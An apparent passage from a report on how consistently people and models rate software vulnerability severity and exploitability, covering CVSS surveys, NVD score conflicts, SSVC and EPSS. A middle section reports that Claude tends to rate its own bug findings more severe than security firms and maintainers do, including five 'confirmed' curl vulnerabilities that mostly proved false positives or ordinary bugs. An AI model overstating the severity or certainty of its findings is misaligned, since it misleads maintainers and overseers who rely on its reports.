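| SQL injection | 7.2 (high) | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 39% |
| Server reveals its version | 5.3 (medium) | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 51% |
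| Acrobat memory error | 7.8 (high) | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
| Chrome memory error | 8.8 (high) | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 47% |
| Banking apps | 7.4 (high) | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 37% |
| Missing cookie setting | 6.1 (medium) | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 32% |

The last column, calculated from the counts, is the chance that two randomly chosen raters put the flaw in the same band. It averages 41%, compared with about 35% if everyone had ignored the descriptions and picked bands at random at the overall rates. A version of kappa for many raters is therefore only 0.09.

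That figure somewhat understates the raters' consistency. The published scores all lie between 5.3 and 8.8, so the vulnerabilities varied little in severity, and a disagreement between "high" and "critical" lowers kappa as much as one between "none" and "critical". Still, the raters were professionals doing a familiar task with a standard form.

About 45% of the ratings fell outside the published band. In an earlier survey of 384 raters by Holm and Afridi (2015), a broadly similar 38% of ratings differed in severity from the NVD's, according to Wunder and colleagues. One would expect less disagreement in that survey, because it used CVSS version 2, for which the NVD had only three bands, and most of its flaws were chosen at random. Both comparisons use another expert's score as the reference, which may itself be wrong.

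### Where the raters parted ways

The Acrobat and Chrome flaws are very similar. In both, the attacker hides a malformed image in a PDF, and the program writes past the end of a buffer when it reads the image. FIRST's published answers differ only on Attack Vector, which is "local" for Acrobat and "network" for Chrome. Acrobat opens a document that is already on the computer, whereas Chrome can fetch the document itself. Of the 99 raters, 70 chose "network" for Chrome and 29 chose "local". For Acrobat, 59 chose "local" and 39 chose "network". Those 39 had a reasonable case, since an attacker would probably send the Acrobat file over a network too.

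Both flaws in the teaching platform are cross-site scripting, in which a website runs an attacker's code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to follow a link that the attacker made, and 73 of 97 raters said this required user interaction. In the stored kind, the attacker saves the code on the site, and it runs for anyone who opens the page. Only 57 of the 97 raters said this required interaction. FIRST's examples count visiting the page as interaction, but a rater could easily think that someone browsing as usual hasn't done anything.

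Raters did worse on Scope. Wunder and colleagues analysed it for five flaws, and for each one between 35% and 39% of raters answered "changed". The official answer is "changed" for the two cross-site scripting flaws, where the fault is in the website and the harm is in the visitor's browser, and "unchanged" for the other three. Raters split nearly the same way on both kinds of flaw, so their answers carried almost no information about which kind they were rating. One participant wrote that asking ten people about Scope gets you "10 coin tosses". Adding raters wouldn't help, because the majority answered wrongly for cross-site scripting. Assured's *CVSS 4.0 Released* explains that CVSS 4.0 drops the Scope question and clarifies User Interaction.

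This confusion strongly affected ratings of the SQL injection flaw. A rater who answered "unchanged" for Scope could reach "critical" only by also judging that the attacker needs no privileges, and just three raters judged so. At least 17 of the 20 "critical" ratings must therefore have come from people who answered "changed".

The disputed questions don't explain all the variation in scores. For stored cross-site scripting, 49 of 97 raters gave a score of high or critical, yet changing the published answer on Scope, User Interaction, or both leaves the score at medium. Those raters probably scored it higher because of their answers to the questions about harm, which Wunder and colleagues left out of their main analysis because the answers depend so much on context. On Confidentiality, 46 raters answered "high", 42 "low" and 9 "none". The published answer is "low", and changing only that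 answer to "high" raises the score from 5.4 (medium) to 7.6 (high).

Raters also differed in which scenario they used to judge harm. FIRST tells them to assume a reasonable worst case. Of the 196 people surveyed, 65 said they usually follow that rule, while 121 said they usually consider a realistic scenario. At least one person thought the server that reveals its version deserved a low score and, to bring the score down, answered that the attacker needed physical access.

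Raters may do better in ordinary work than they did in the survey. The median participant said that three people are usually involved in scoring a vulnerability, and more than half said that colleagues always or often review their scores. Raters also tend to know more about the flaw than they could learn from a one-paragraph description. A labelling project that sends short descriptions to people working alone would be more like the survey than like ordinary work.

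### A coefficient that depends on the order of the answers

Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient. They divided the variance of the raters' answers by the variance that would result from choosing every available answer equally often, then subtracted the result from 1. For User Interaction on the stored cross-site scripting flaw, the coefficient was 0.02, which means almost no agreement. For Scope, it was between 0.04 and 0.08.

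Calculating a variance requires numbers, so the four Attack Vector answers are treated as equally spaced points on a scale from network through adjacent and local to physical. This can make the coefficient higher where raters agree less often. On Attack Vector, it was 0.33 for Chrome (classed as poor) and 0.75 for the banking apps (classed as moderate). Raters split 66 to 29 to 4 between network, adjacent and local on the banking apps, so two randomly chosen raters would give the same answer 53% of the time, compared with 58% for Chrome.

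The banking apps have a higher coefficient because "adjacent" is one step from "network", while "local" is two. If "adjacent" and "local" swapped places on the scale, the banking apps' coefficient would fall to 0.34 and Chrome's would rise to 0.83. The usual order makes sense as a measure of distance, but the steps aren't equal in the CVSS formula, where going from network to adjacent lowers the weight by 0.23 and going from adjacent to local lowers it by only another 0.07. Anyone comparing such coefficients across questions should look at the counts as well.

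### The same raters nine months later

Disagreement between people might be tolerable if each person applied a consistent standard, since one could then correct for the differences. To test for this consistency, Wunder and colleagues asked participants to score some of the flaws again nine months later, and 59 did. Each scored two flaws from the first survey and two that were new to them.

| Flaw | Same band | Lower | Higher |
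|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server reveals its version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Acrobat memory error | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing cookie setting | 12 | 8 | 7 |

The headline figure of 68% is the share of participants who changed at least one of their two repeated severity ratings. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to another band. Forty people changed at least one rating, so 11 of them must have changed both, which is what one would expect if every rating had been about equally likely to move. There's no sign that a few careless people caused most of the changes. The ratings didn't drift in one direction either, since 27 rose and 24 fell.

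Raters matched their own earlier band 57% of the time. For the same four flaws, two different raters in the main survey agreed about 42% of the time. Raters have individual standards, but knowing who gave a rating helps less than one might hope, because much of the disagreement is occasion noise, meaning variation in the same person's ratings from one time to another. Some of these changes may be due to learning, and the 59 raters were volunteers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

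Raters as a group were more consistent than individual raters. In the *CVSS Followup Survey Results*, 32 people who were new to the banking apps split 23 to 9 between "network" and "adjacent". The 99 people who scored this flaw in the main survey had split 66 to 29, with 4 choosing "local". A single label for this flaw is hard to predict, but the proportion of raters on each side seems fairly stable.

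### Does experience help?

Wunder and colleagues also looked for traits that distinguish good raters. They counted how many of five disputed questions each person answered correctly according to FIRST's documents. The group that scored the cross-site scripting and SQL injection flaws averaged 2.8 out of 5. Each of that group's questions had two possible answers, so random guessing would average 2.5. The other group averaged 3.2.

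They then ran a regression to see which traits went with more right answers. Years of using CVSS had no effect, nor did taking FIRST's training course or claiming to know the documents well. People who said they consult the documents while scoring did better, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and so did people who answered seven test questions about the documents correctly. This is partly circular, because answers counted as right if they matched the documents. But it suggests that written rules can help raters agree if they read them, and around 30% of the participants had never read the documents.

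All the traits together explained only 12% of the variation (R-squared was 0.118). Five disputed answers are a poor test of expertise, so this result doesn't show that expertise hardly matters. In the second group, the standard deviation of the totals was 1.1, compared with about 1.07 if all 99 people had been equally skilled and each answer had been a matter of luck. There was therefore very little consistent difference between people for experience to explain.

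An earlier experiment appears to contradict the finding about experience. In *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) recruited 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students who specialised in security, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years in the field. None had scored flaws with CVSS version 3 before. They all attended the same introductory seminar, then had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from written descriptions. An answer counted as right if it matched the one given by the expert group that designs CVSS. The researchers left out the Scope metric because even the designers were arguing about it.

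Security knowledge clearly helped. In a preprint of the study, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), the untrained students got Attack Complexity wrong 47% of the time, compared with 35% for both the security students and the professionals. But the professionals clearly beat the security students on only one question, User Interaction, which they got wrong 28% of the time, while each group of students got it wrong 45% of the time.

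The evidence on years of experience comes from just 13 professionals who answered a questionnaire. Each additional year in security was associated with 14% lower odds of error on User Interaction and 20% lower odds on Privileges Required. Both estimates are barely statistically significant, and Allodi and colleagues found no clear effect on the other five questions.

The two studies overlap too little to conflict much. Wunder and colleagues counted years of using CVSS, while Allodi and colleagues counted years in security. Of the ten answers in Wunder and colleagues' test, five were about Scope, which Allodi and colleagues excluded, two were about User Interaction, and none were about Privileges Required. Working in security may well teach people when an attack needs a victim's help or a password without teaching them how FIRST defines Scope.

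Both studies suggest that it is worth paying for raters with some security training, but that a long career doesn't guarantee better CVSS answers. Participants didn't read code in either study, so the results don't show whether experience helps a rater work out what an attack could do by reading a program's code.

Allodi and colleagues also found that participants often got individual answers wrong, but their overall severity estimates were only slightly off on average. Most mistakes were off by a single step, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. An average over many people can therefore look accurate even when individual people's scores are not.

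### Disagreement in public databases

Anyone who wants severity labels in bulk will probably take them from the NVD rather than hire raters. Some NVD entries have identical descriptions, which allows a rough check on consistency. In *The Flaw Within* (2023), Zhang, Cai and colleagues found 2,234 sets of such entries, and the scores differed in 528 of them (24%). Raters disagreed most often about the Privileges Required metric.

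Some of these are mistakes in scoring. Two entries for flaws in Cisco software say that the attacker must persuade a user to click a link, but only one is scored as requiring user interaction. In other cases the scores are right and the description is wrong. Three entries for HPE Data Protector, a backup program, describe an attack that lets a stranger run code remotely, yet their scores are 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. When Zhang and colleagues read the original reports, they found three different flaws. One did let a stranger run code, another only let them crash the service, and the third needed local access. Somebody had apparently copied the first description to the other two entries.

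The 24% therefore reflects more than rater disagreement. The cause matters less for training, because a model that reads only the description could not predict all three HPE scores. The description lacks the text that would distinguish the flaws.

CVE numbering authorities, the organisations that issue CVEs, include software companies, security firms and government agencies, and many publish their own CVSS scores. *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches* (Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison, using 34,557 flaws in the NVD that have one score from the NVD's analysts and another from an issuer. The two scores differed on at least one of the eight questions for 22,646 flaws, or 66%. The share rose from 52% for flaws published in 2020 to 72% for those published in 2023.

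The way the NVD chooses what to score and display may inflate this rate. According to Debricked, a software security company, the NVD accepts the scores of its most trusted issuers and checks only a tenth of those scores. When the NVD's score matches the issuer's, its web pages show only the issuer's. Agreement may therefore be under-represented among flaws with two scores, although the dataset includes 11,911 cases of it.

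Miranda and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to context, and give convincing examples. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, has the maximum score of 10 in the NVD, whose analysts assume the worst case. The software company Wibu gave it 8.6 in one product, where the attacker first needs a valid certificate, and 9.5 in another, where no credentials are needed. All three scores can be right because they apply to different programs that contain the same library. If a dataset stores one score for the CVE and omits the product's name, these correct distinctions look like noise.

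Context doesn't explain all of it, since issuers also seem to have house styles:

| Issuer | Flaws | Same score as NVD | NVD higher | NVD lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB | 2,659 | 89 | 2,529 | 41 |
| GitHub | 4,481 | 1,510 | 1,857 | 1,114 |
| Cisco | 1,488 | 829 | 418 | 241 |
| Wordfence | 1,056 | 481 | 138 | 437 |

The NVD scored higher than VulDB on 95% of the flaws they both rated. VulDB catalogues flaws in other people's software, so its lower scores probably don't come from inside knowledge of the products. Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress sites, tended to score higher than the NVD. These gaps look like differences in strictness between organisations, like the one between the two engineers who labelled Python programs. A model trained on labels pooled from all these sources might learn that WordPress flaws are worse than others, when part of the difference comes from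 who scored them. No one appears to have tested this on a reward model for code.

### Models as scorers, and a shrinking supply of second opinions

If each issuer has its own consistent way of scoring, a model should be able to learn it. Miranda and colleagues trained CVSS-BERT, a small language model, to predict CVSS answers from descriptions of flaws, including answers that issuers adapted to their own products. They report F1 scores above 90% and conclude that the issuers follow regular patterns. That fits the one-sided gaps in the table and should make it somewhat easier to correct for strictness, since a steady difference is easier to remove than random error.

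It is weaker evidence that the model can judge severity, partly because the answers are so uneven. The NVD chose "low" on Attack Complexity for 95% of the flaws with two scores, so a program that always output "low" would almost always match it. A model that reproduces an issuer's answers also reproduces that issuer's mistakes, so testing whether the model is right would require answers that someone had checked against the software itself.

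Human second opinions are becoming scarcer. In April 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the NVD, decided to add scores and other data to only some incoming CVEs. When its analysts skip a flaw, the only public severity label may be the issuer's, if the issuer provided one.

This is a problem for people who build datasets from the NVD. With fewer flaws scored by both the NVD and an issuer, it becomes harder to estimate how far the issuer's scores differ from the NVD's, just as issuers supply a larger share of the scores. The mix of labels also changes over time. The NVD has usually scored higher than the issuers, so a dataset that uses the issuer's score only when the NVD's is missing could show severity falling after April 2026 even if the flaws were no milder. Keeping the source of each score and the eight answers behind it would at least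 let a builder detect the shift.

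## Severity ratings by model, security firm and maintainer for bugs found by Claude

Second opinions on severity are becoming scarcer as the NVD scales back, but a new public source of them appeared in 2026. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws. For each flaw it reports, it publishes severity ratings from up to three parties: Claude, an outside security firm, and the software's maintainer, who decides which reported flaws to fix. Unlike the survey participants who scored one-paragraph descriptions, these raters can examine the code. However, most findings never get a second rating, and the ones that do aren't typical, so the published agreement figures may not represent all findings.

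### From Claude's rating to the maintainer's

Claude searches a project's code and gives each suspected flaw a severity from low to critical. One of six security firms then tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is real, rates it again and writes a report for the maintainer. The maintainer may then add a final rating, usually in a public security advisory.

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers. It sent 3,225 of them (63%) without a check by an outside security firm, in some cases at the maintainer's request. Only the other 1,862 could have severity ratings from the model, a firm and the maintainer.

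The first agreement figures came out in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind many of the findings. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that contractors who reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports gave the same severity as Claude in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called these figures impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic hadn't revealed how often the model flagged harmless code.

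An update in May partly filled that gap. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had by then checked 1,752 findings that Claude rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical. They lowered the other 493, or 31% of the real findings, to medium or low.

This is hard to reconcile with the April figure. Anthropic sent contractors only its highest-severity bugs, so nearly all of the 198 were presumably high or critical. If 89% kept their exact rating, not much more than 11% can have dropped out of the top two levels. The gap between 11% and 31% is too large to be chance. Perhaps the contractors saw the clearest cases first, but Anthropic hasn't explained the gap.

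By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed that 6,009 of them, or 94.2%, were real bugs. This count includes bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because they fall outside the project's threat model, which describes the attackers and uses the project tries to protect against.

### The November table

Anthropic's dashboard also compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings:

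| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |
| Total | 189 | 1,222 | 402 | 55 | 1,868 |

Claude's and the security firms' severity ratings match for 88.0% of findings and are within one level for 97.9%. Kappa is 0.78, far higher than in any of the controlled CVSS studies. The firms gave the lower rating in 169 of the 225 disagreements. Most of these were findings that Claude rated critical. The firms lowered 44% of those, but changed only 4% of the findings Claude rated high.

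In this table, the security firms kept 96% of the findings that Claude rated high or critical at those two levels. In May, they kept 69% of the real ones there. The way findings reach the table is a simpler explanation for the increase than a change in the firms' judgment, though that is also possible. The table covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of flaws that it has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes reporting the critical and high ones. A finding that a firm lowers to medium therefore gets lower priority and may not reach the table for a long time.

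By May, reviewers had lowered 493 real findings from the top two levels to medium or low, yet the November table contains only 57 such findings. Unless the reviewers later changed their minds, more than 400 of the downgrades are missing from the table. The 88% agreement rate covers mostly findings serious enough to report, and the rate among all confirmed findings is probably lower.

### Overrating and selection

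Some of the drop from Claude's severity ratings to the firms' in the May figures would have happened even if Claude and the firms were equally strict, because Anthropic chose findings for review largely by Claude's own rating. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that Claude exaggerates severity.

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws, of which 200 are truly high and 800 truly medium. Two raters work independently, and each picks the right level 90% of the time. The first rater calls 260 flaws high, of which 180 are truly high and 80 are truly medium. If the second rater reviews only those 260, they will call 170 of them high (162 of the 180 and 8 of the 80). So 35% of the "high" findings drop to medium, although neither rater is stricter than the other. If the second rater had also reviewed the other 740 flaws, they would have called 90 of them high.

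By May, Claude had rated 27% of the 23,019 candidate findings in Anthropic's programme high or critical. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings by then. Reviewers had checked 1,752 high or critical findings, so those two levels made up roughly 92% of the reviewed set.

However, selection probably can't explain why the firms lowered 110 findings from critical to high and raised only 14 from high to critical. If Claude and the firms were equally strict, findings that Claude called critical would have to be roughly eight times as likely to reach the table as those it called high, which seems unlikely because Anthropic was giving priority to both. Claude seems to use "critical" more readily than the firms do. It is unknown how much of the 31% drop in May reflects overrating. Finding out would require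 sending the firms a random sample that includes plenty of findings Claude rated medium or low.

### Whether the firms are anchored

Agreement between two raters is good evidence only if they judged independently. Reviewers who have seen another rating tend to give a similar one, which psychologists call anchoring. If a firm's engineer is torn between medium and high, and the report is already rated high, they will probably choose high, and the dataset will have two matching labels that represent little more than one opinion.

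Anchoring can inflate agreement a lot. Suppose a firm and Claude would match 60% of the time if they worked separately, but the firm's engineer accepts Claude's rating in 70% of cases. The ratings would then match in 70% + 0.3 × 60% = 88% of cases, which happens to be the published figure. Any mistakes in the ratings the engineer accepted would also look confirmed.

It isn't clear whether the firms see Claude's rating. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that Claude's severity goes on the report before any outside review, but not whether it is hidden from the reviewers. Several titles on the dashboard include a severity, such as "[SECURITY: critical] Universal ECDSA certificate forgery for arbitrary hosts". Those titles may have been written after the firm's review, but they suggest that a rating sometimes accompanies the text. Even without the label, a report that describes a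 "complete authentication bypass" gives the reviewer a strong hint about the severity.

The firms changed 44% of Claude's critical ratings, so they accepted at most 56% of those without thought. Their near-total agreement with Claude on "high" ratings could come from anchoring, missing downgrades or genuine agreement. Anthropic could measure anchoring by hiding Claude's rating from reviewers on a random half of the reports and comparing the two halves.

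### Maintainers rate lower still

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Among findings on the ledger that had both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers must therefore have rated at least 44% of Claude's high and critical findings lower than high.

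Garrity doesn't say how many findings these percentages are based on, and the ledger has since grown from 2,736 entries to 7,349, so the percentages may have changed. They also leave out most rejected reports, because a maintainer who thinks a reported bug isn't a vulnerability has little reason to publish an advisory with a severity rating.

In a smaller check reported by Help Net Security, the software supply chain company Echo examined 27 findings that had received CVEs. Claude had rated eight of them critical, but maintainers and independent raters scored only one of those eight as critical. Overall, Claude rated 13 of the 27 findings higher than they did and one lower.

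Temporal is a server that runs long tasks, called workflows, and keeps different groups' workflows apart. Claude reported that someone in one group could tamper with another group's workflows, and rated the flaw critical. Temporal's maintainers gave it a low CVSS score of 2.3 because the attacker must already control a group that holds a privileged internal credential, and can then affect only workflows they know about. Anthropic's published record of the finding, *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal*, shows that Claude had found the flaw by reading the code and that nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program.

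Claude rated a flaw reported to MinIO, which makes storage software, as critical. The security firm rated it high, and MinIO rated it medium. The attack requires a login token with full control of the system and only lets the attacker read data. Someone who already has that token can presumably do worse without the flaw.

Anthropic explains the overall gap in a similar way. It says the firms rate lower because they take into account the severity rules that many projects have, which Claude can't see when it rates a finding. If so, Anthropic could close part of the gap by giving Claude those rules. Maintainers don't always rate low. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, describe 22 flaws that an earlier Claude model found in the Firefox browser, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

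### Curl's five findings

In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan the code of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, on the project's behalf and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes on daniel.haxx.se that the project's security team spent some hours on the list and accepted one vulnerability, at low severity. The team classed another as an ordinary bug and the other three as false positives.

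"Confirmed" meant only that the model had reread the source code. The three false positives concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. The curl project expects programmers who use curl to read that documentation and take care, so it doesn't count the behaviour as a flaw. A reviewer who saw only the code could reasonably disagree, and two experts might also disagree about a function that is safe only if its callers are careful.

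A larger batch followed on 5 November, when Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that the team initially accepted five, all as low severity, and classed 36 as bugs but not vulnerabilities. Three were not bugs, and the patch suggested for the remaining one would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

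Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified what curl considers a vulnerability. Anthropic's 94.2% is closer in meaning to the 91%, since it counts real bugs even when they fall outside a project's threat model. It could greatly overstate the share of findings that maintainers would accept as vulnerabilities, at least for a project like curl. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but labeled far too many findings as vulnerabilities. In slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) had already described AI as "great at finding bugs" but still weak at understanding security context.

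Curl has been raising its bar for "low" severity, and now gives no severity to some far-fetched problems that it would once have accepted. Two identical flaws could therefore get different labels if someone reported one in January and the other in November. When curl announced a high-severity vulnerability for October, it had published only two others since 2021, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

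### Reasons to rate low

Maintainers know their software best, but their ratings can also create trouble for them and their users. Many organisations run scanners that flag any program that has a CVE scored above some threshold, and some have contracts that require them to deal with each alert within a set number of days. Stenberg complains on daniel.haxx.se that such alerts have led people to delete parts of their operating systems. A maintainer who wants to spare users this trouble, or to avoid their emails, has a reason to choose the lower of two defensible ratings. This doesn't show that curl's ratings are too low, and a project that has already promised to fix every accepted flaw may have little to gain from lowering its ratings.

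Anthropic's new disclosure rules may add to the pressure on maintainers' severity ratings. Under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to publish details of critical and high-severity flaws it reports from January 2027 after 30 days, and of all others after 45, unless a patch comes out sooner. When it disagrees with a maintainer about severity, it generally defers to the maintainer, with exceptions such as when attackers are already using the flaw. A maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high could therefore gain 15 days to fix it.

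It makes sense to defer to maintainers in a dispute about deadlines, since they have to do the work, but their rating isn't necessarily the right one for a dataset. Incentives can also inflate severity ratings. A company demonstrating its model benefits when the model's findings sound serious, and Anthropic's announcements have emphasised the high and critical ones.

### Which rating to train on

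Nobody appears to have published a reward model trained on these ratings, so the effect of choosing one source of ratings over another has to be inferred.

Claude's ratings are the easiest to get, because every finding has one. But a model trained on them would mostly learn to imitate Claude, including its tendency to rate bugs as critical, and the data would contain no human judgement.

The firm's rating looks like the best default for a model that has to judge code without knowing where it will run. The firm has tried to reproduce the flaw, and because six firms cover hundreds of projects, their standards probably vary less than those of hundreds of maintainers. The firms should rate each finding before they see Claude's rating. The dataset also needs the findings they rejected or downgraded, many of which are missing from the ledger. A model trained without these would learn that almost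 every plausible report describes a serious vulnerability.

A maintainer's ratings suit a model that works for that maintainer's project. Pooling ratings from many projects, like pooling scores from different CVE issuers, risks teaching the model only which sources rate low, which doesn't help with a new project. Including each project's security policy and documentation in the input at least gives the model a chance to learn why the ratings differ. Curl's 36 "just bugs" would be particularly useful examples because they are real defects that a careful team decided were not vulnerabilities.

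Storing the ratings separately, with the reasons for each, is better than averaging them. For the Temporal flaw, averaging "critical" and "low" would give a rating between medium and high, which neither party believed.

The ledger doesn't supply those reasons. Garrity points out in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that it omits the CVSS answers behind the ratings, and that the parties may not all have used CVSS. A dataset builder could see from the ratings alone that Claude and MinIO were two levels apart, but not that the attacker needed a token with full control of the system.

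## Whether a vulnerability can and will be exploited

Raters usually assume that an attack will succeed when they rate a flaw's severity. Microsoft says it does this for flaws in its own products, and adds that for some of them only a dedicated attacker with a lot of resources would succeed. Raters therefore have to judge exploitability separately, and their answers vary partly because "exploitable" has several meanings.

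### Four meanings of "exploitable"

An expert who calls a flaw exploitable could be making any of these claims:

| Claim | What would prove it | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's input can reach the flaw | An input that triggers it | A check that blocks every route to it |
| An attack is possible in principle | A working attack | A proof covering everything the program can do, which is rarely practical |
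| A person or model of a stated skill could build the attack | That person or model builds it | Many failed attempts, though only weakly |
| Someone will use an attack within a stated time | A recorded attack | The end of the period, if no attack went unnoticed |

Two experts could disagree about whether a flaw is exploitable without either being wrong. Carlini and colleagues describe such a flaw, which Claude found in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. A specially made video file causes FFmpeg to write a few bytes outside the memory it set aside and crash. One expert could call this exploitable because a stranger's file can reach the flaw and bring down a service. Another could call it not exploitable because it would be hard to take over a machine with a few stray bytes, which is roughly what Carlini and colleagues thought. The first expert is considering whether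 an attacker can reach the flaw, while the second is considering how much skill the attack would take. They also have different attacks in mind, a crash and a takeover, so a question about exploitability should name the attacker's goal.

A dataset will label many more vulnerabilities as exploitable if the label means they can be exploited than if it means they will be. *Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) examined about 103,000 vulnerabilities. It found evidence of a functional exploit, meaning one that does all the harm the flaw allows, for 32,093 of them (about 31%), but evidence of real attacks for only 4,084 (about 4%). Cyentia Institute's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System* found a similar attack rate in a different set of 25,159 vulnerabilities. Attackers exploited 3.7% of these within a year of publication, though the rate was 37.1% among those for which weaponized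 exploit code existed.

### How far analysts agree, question by question

SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a decision tree developed at Carnegie Mellon University, separates some of these questions. An analyst answers a few questions to reach a recommended action instead of a score. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a version with four actions, from "track" (fixing the flaw on the normal schedule) up to "act" (fixing it as soon as possible).

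CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* reports a small test of an early version. Six analysts, five of whom had designed the system, judged nine flaws, once as the software's supplier and once as an organisation that runs it. The measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters:

| Question | Possible answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: is there public exploit code, or a known attack? | 3 | 0.81 |
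| Technical impact: would an attacker gain partial or total control? | 2 | 0.68 |
| Exposure: how open is the affected system to attackers? | 3 | 0.48 |
| Portfolio value: how much does the product matter to its supplier? | 2 | 0.26 |
| Mission impact: how badly would the organisation's work suffer? | 5 | 0.15 |
| Safety impact: how badly could people be hurt? | 5 | 0.12 |
| Recommended action for the supplier | 4 | 0.23 |
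| Recommended action for the organisation running the software | 4 | 0.30 |

The analysts agreed much more on factual questions than on questions about consequences. CERT/CC warns against comparing kappas for questions with different numbers of possible answers, but the pattern also holds between questions with the same number. Analysts agreed more on exploitation than on exposure, and more on technical impact than on portfolio value. Agreement on the recommended actions was also low, since they depend partly on the disputed answers.

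The test probably overstates how much analysts agree on the facts. Every analyst received the same information sheet describing the state of exploitation, so nobody had to search for exploit code or reports of attacks. In earlier informal tests, analysts who did their own searching often disagreed because they understood the situation differently. The analysts in this test also discussed their differences and could change their answers before the designers calculated kappa.

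Agreement among analysts doesn't make their answer correct, either. For a flaw in Sitemagic, a program for building websites, the sheet said there "appears to be active exploitation", but its evidence was a link to exploit code. The analysts' most common answer was "active", although published code would normally support only the middle answer, "proof of concept".

Disagreement about consequences is harder to fix with a better information sheet. For an insulin pump that an attacker could trigger remotely, some analysts' answers about mission impact were two steps apart on the five-step scale, and nobody chose the step between them. CERT/CC found that the analysts had made very different background assumptions. It added advice on gathering information and dropped the question about portfolio value, but didn't repeat the test.

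These assumptions can determine the outcome. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, had a security team answer CISA's SSVC questions for 600 Microsoft flaws. Thirteen of these were in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), a public list of flaws that attackers have used. The team worked out the recommendation for low, medium and high impact rather than guessing how much the affected systems matter. At low impact, none of the 13 exploited flaws reached "act". At medium impact eight did, and at high impact all 13 did.

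CISA avoids this problem by leaving the question blank in the SSVC answers it publishes, since only the affected organisation can answer it. *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) needed complete answers to test language models, so it used three invented organisations: a power plant (high impact), a supermarket (medium) and a leisure centre (low). It then compared four older models' recommendations on 384 flaws with those that followed from CISA's answers. All four models overstated the urgency more often than they understated it. The comparison measures only how well the models matched one agency's answers.

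The CERT/CC test had no direct question about whether an attack is possible in principle or how much skill it would take. The closest was the exploitation question, which covers what people have already built or done. The nearest evidence on whether an attacker can reach a vulnerability is the moderate agreement about exposure and the split among CVSS raters over whether an attack comes through the network. The nearest evidence on difficulty is that first-time CVSS raters often misjudged attack complexity, which is only a rough stand-in for skill.

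### A statistical forecast: EPSS

Forecasts of whether someone will use a flaw can be checked against what happens. The best-known statistical forecast is EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, from FIRST, the nonprofit behind CVSS. Every day it estimates the probability that attackers will use each published flaw in the next 30 days. The model is trained on past attacks, using features such as the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS answers, and whether exploit code is public.

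Thirty days is a short period, and the probabilities look small partly for that reason. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, convert them to a year by assuming that the risk stays constant:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − 30-day probability)^(365/30)

If the risk stays constant, a 2% chance of exploitation over 30 days becomes about 22% over a year. So an expert who thinks an attack is likely this year may agree with one who thinks it is unlikely this month. The risk rarely stays constant, though, so the conversion is only a rough guide.

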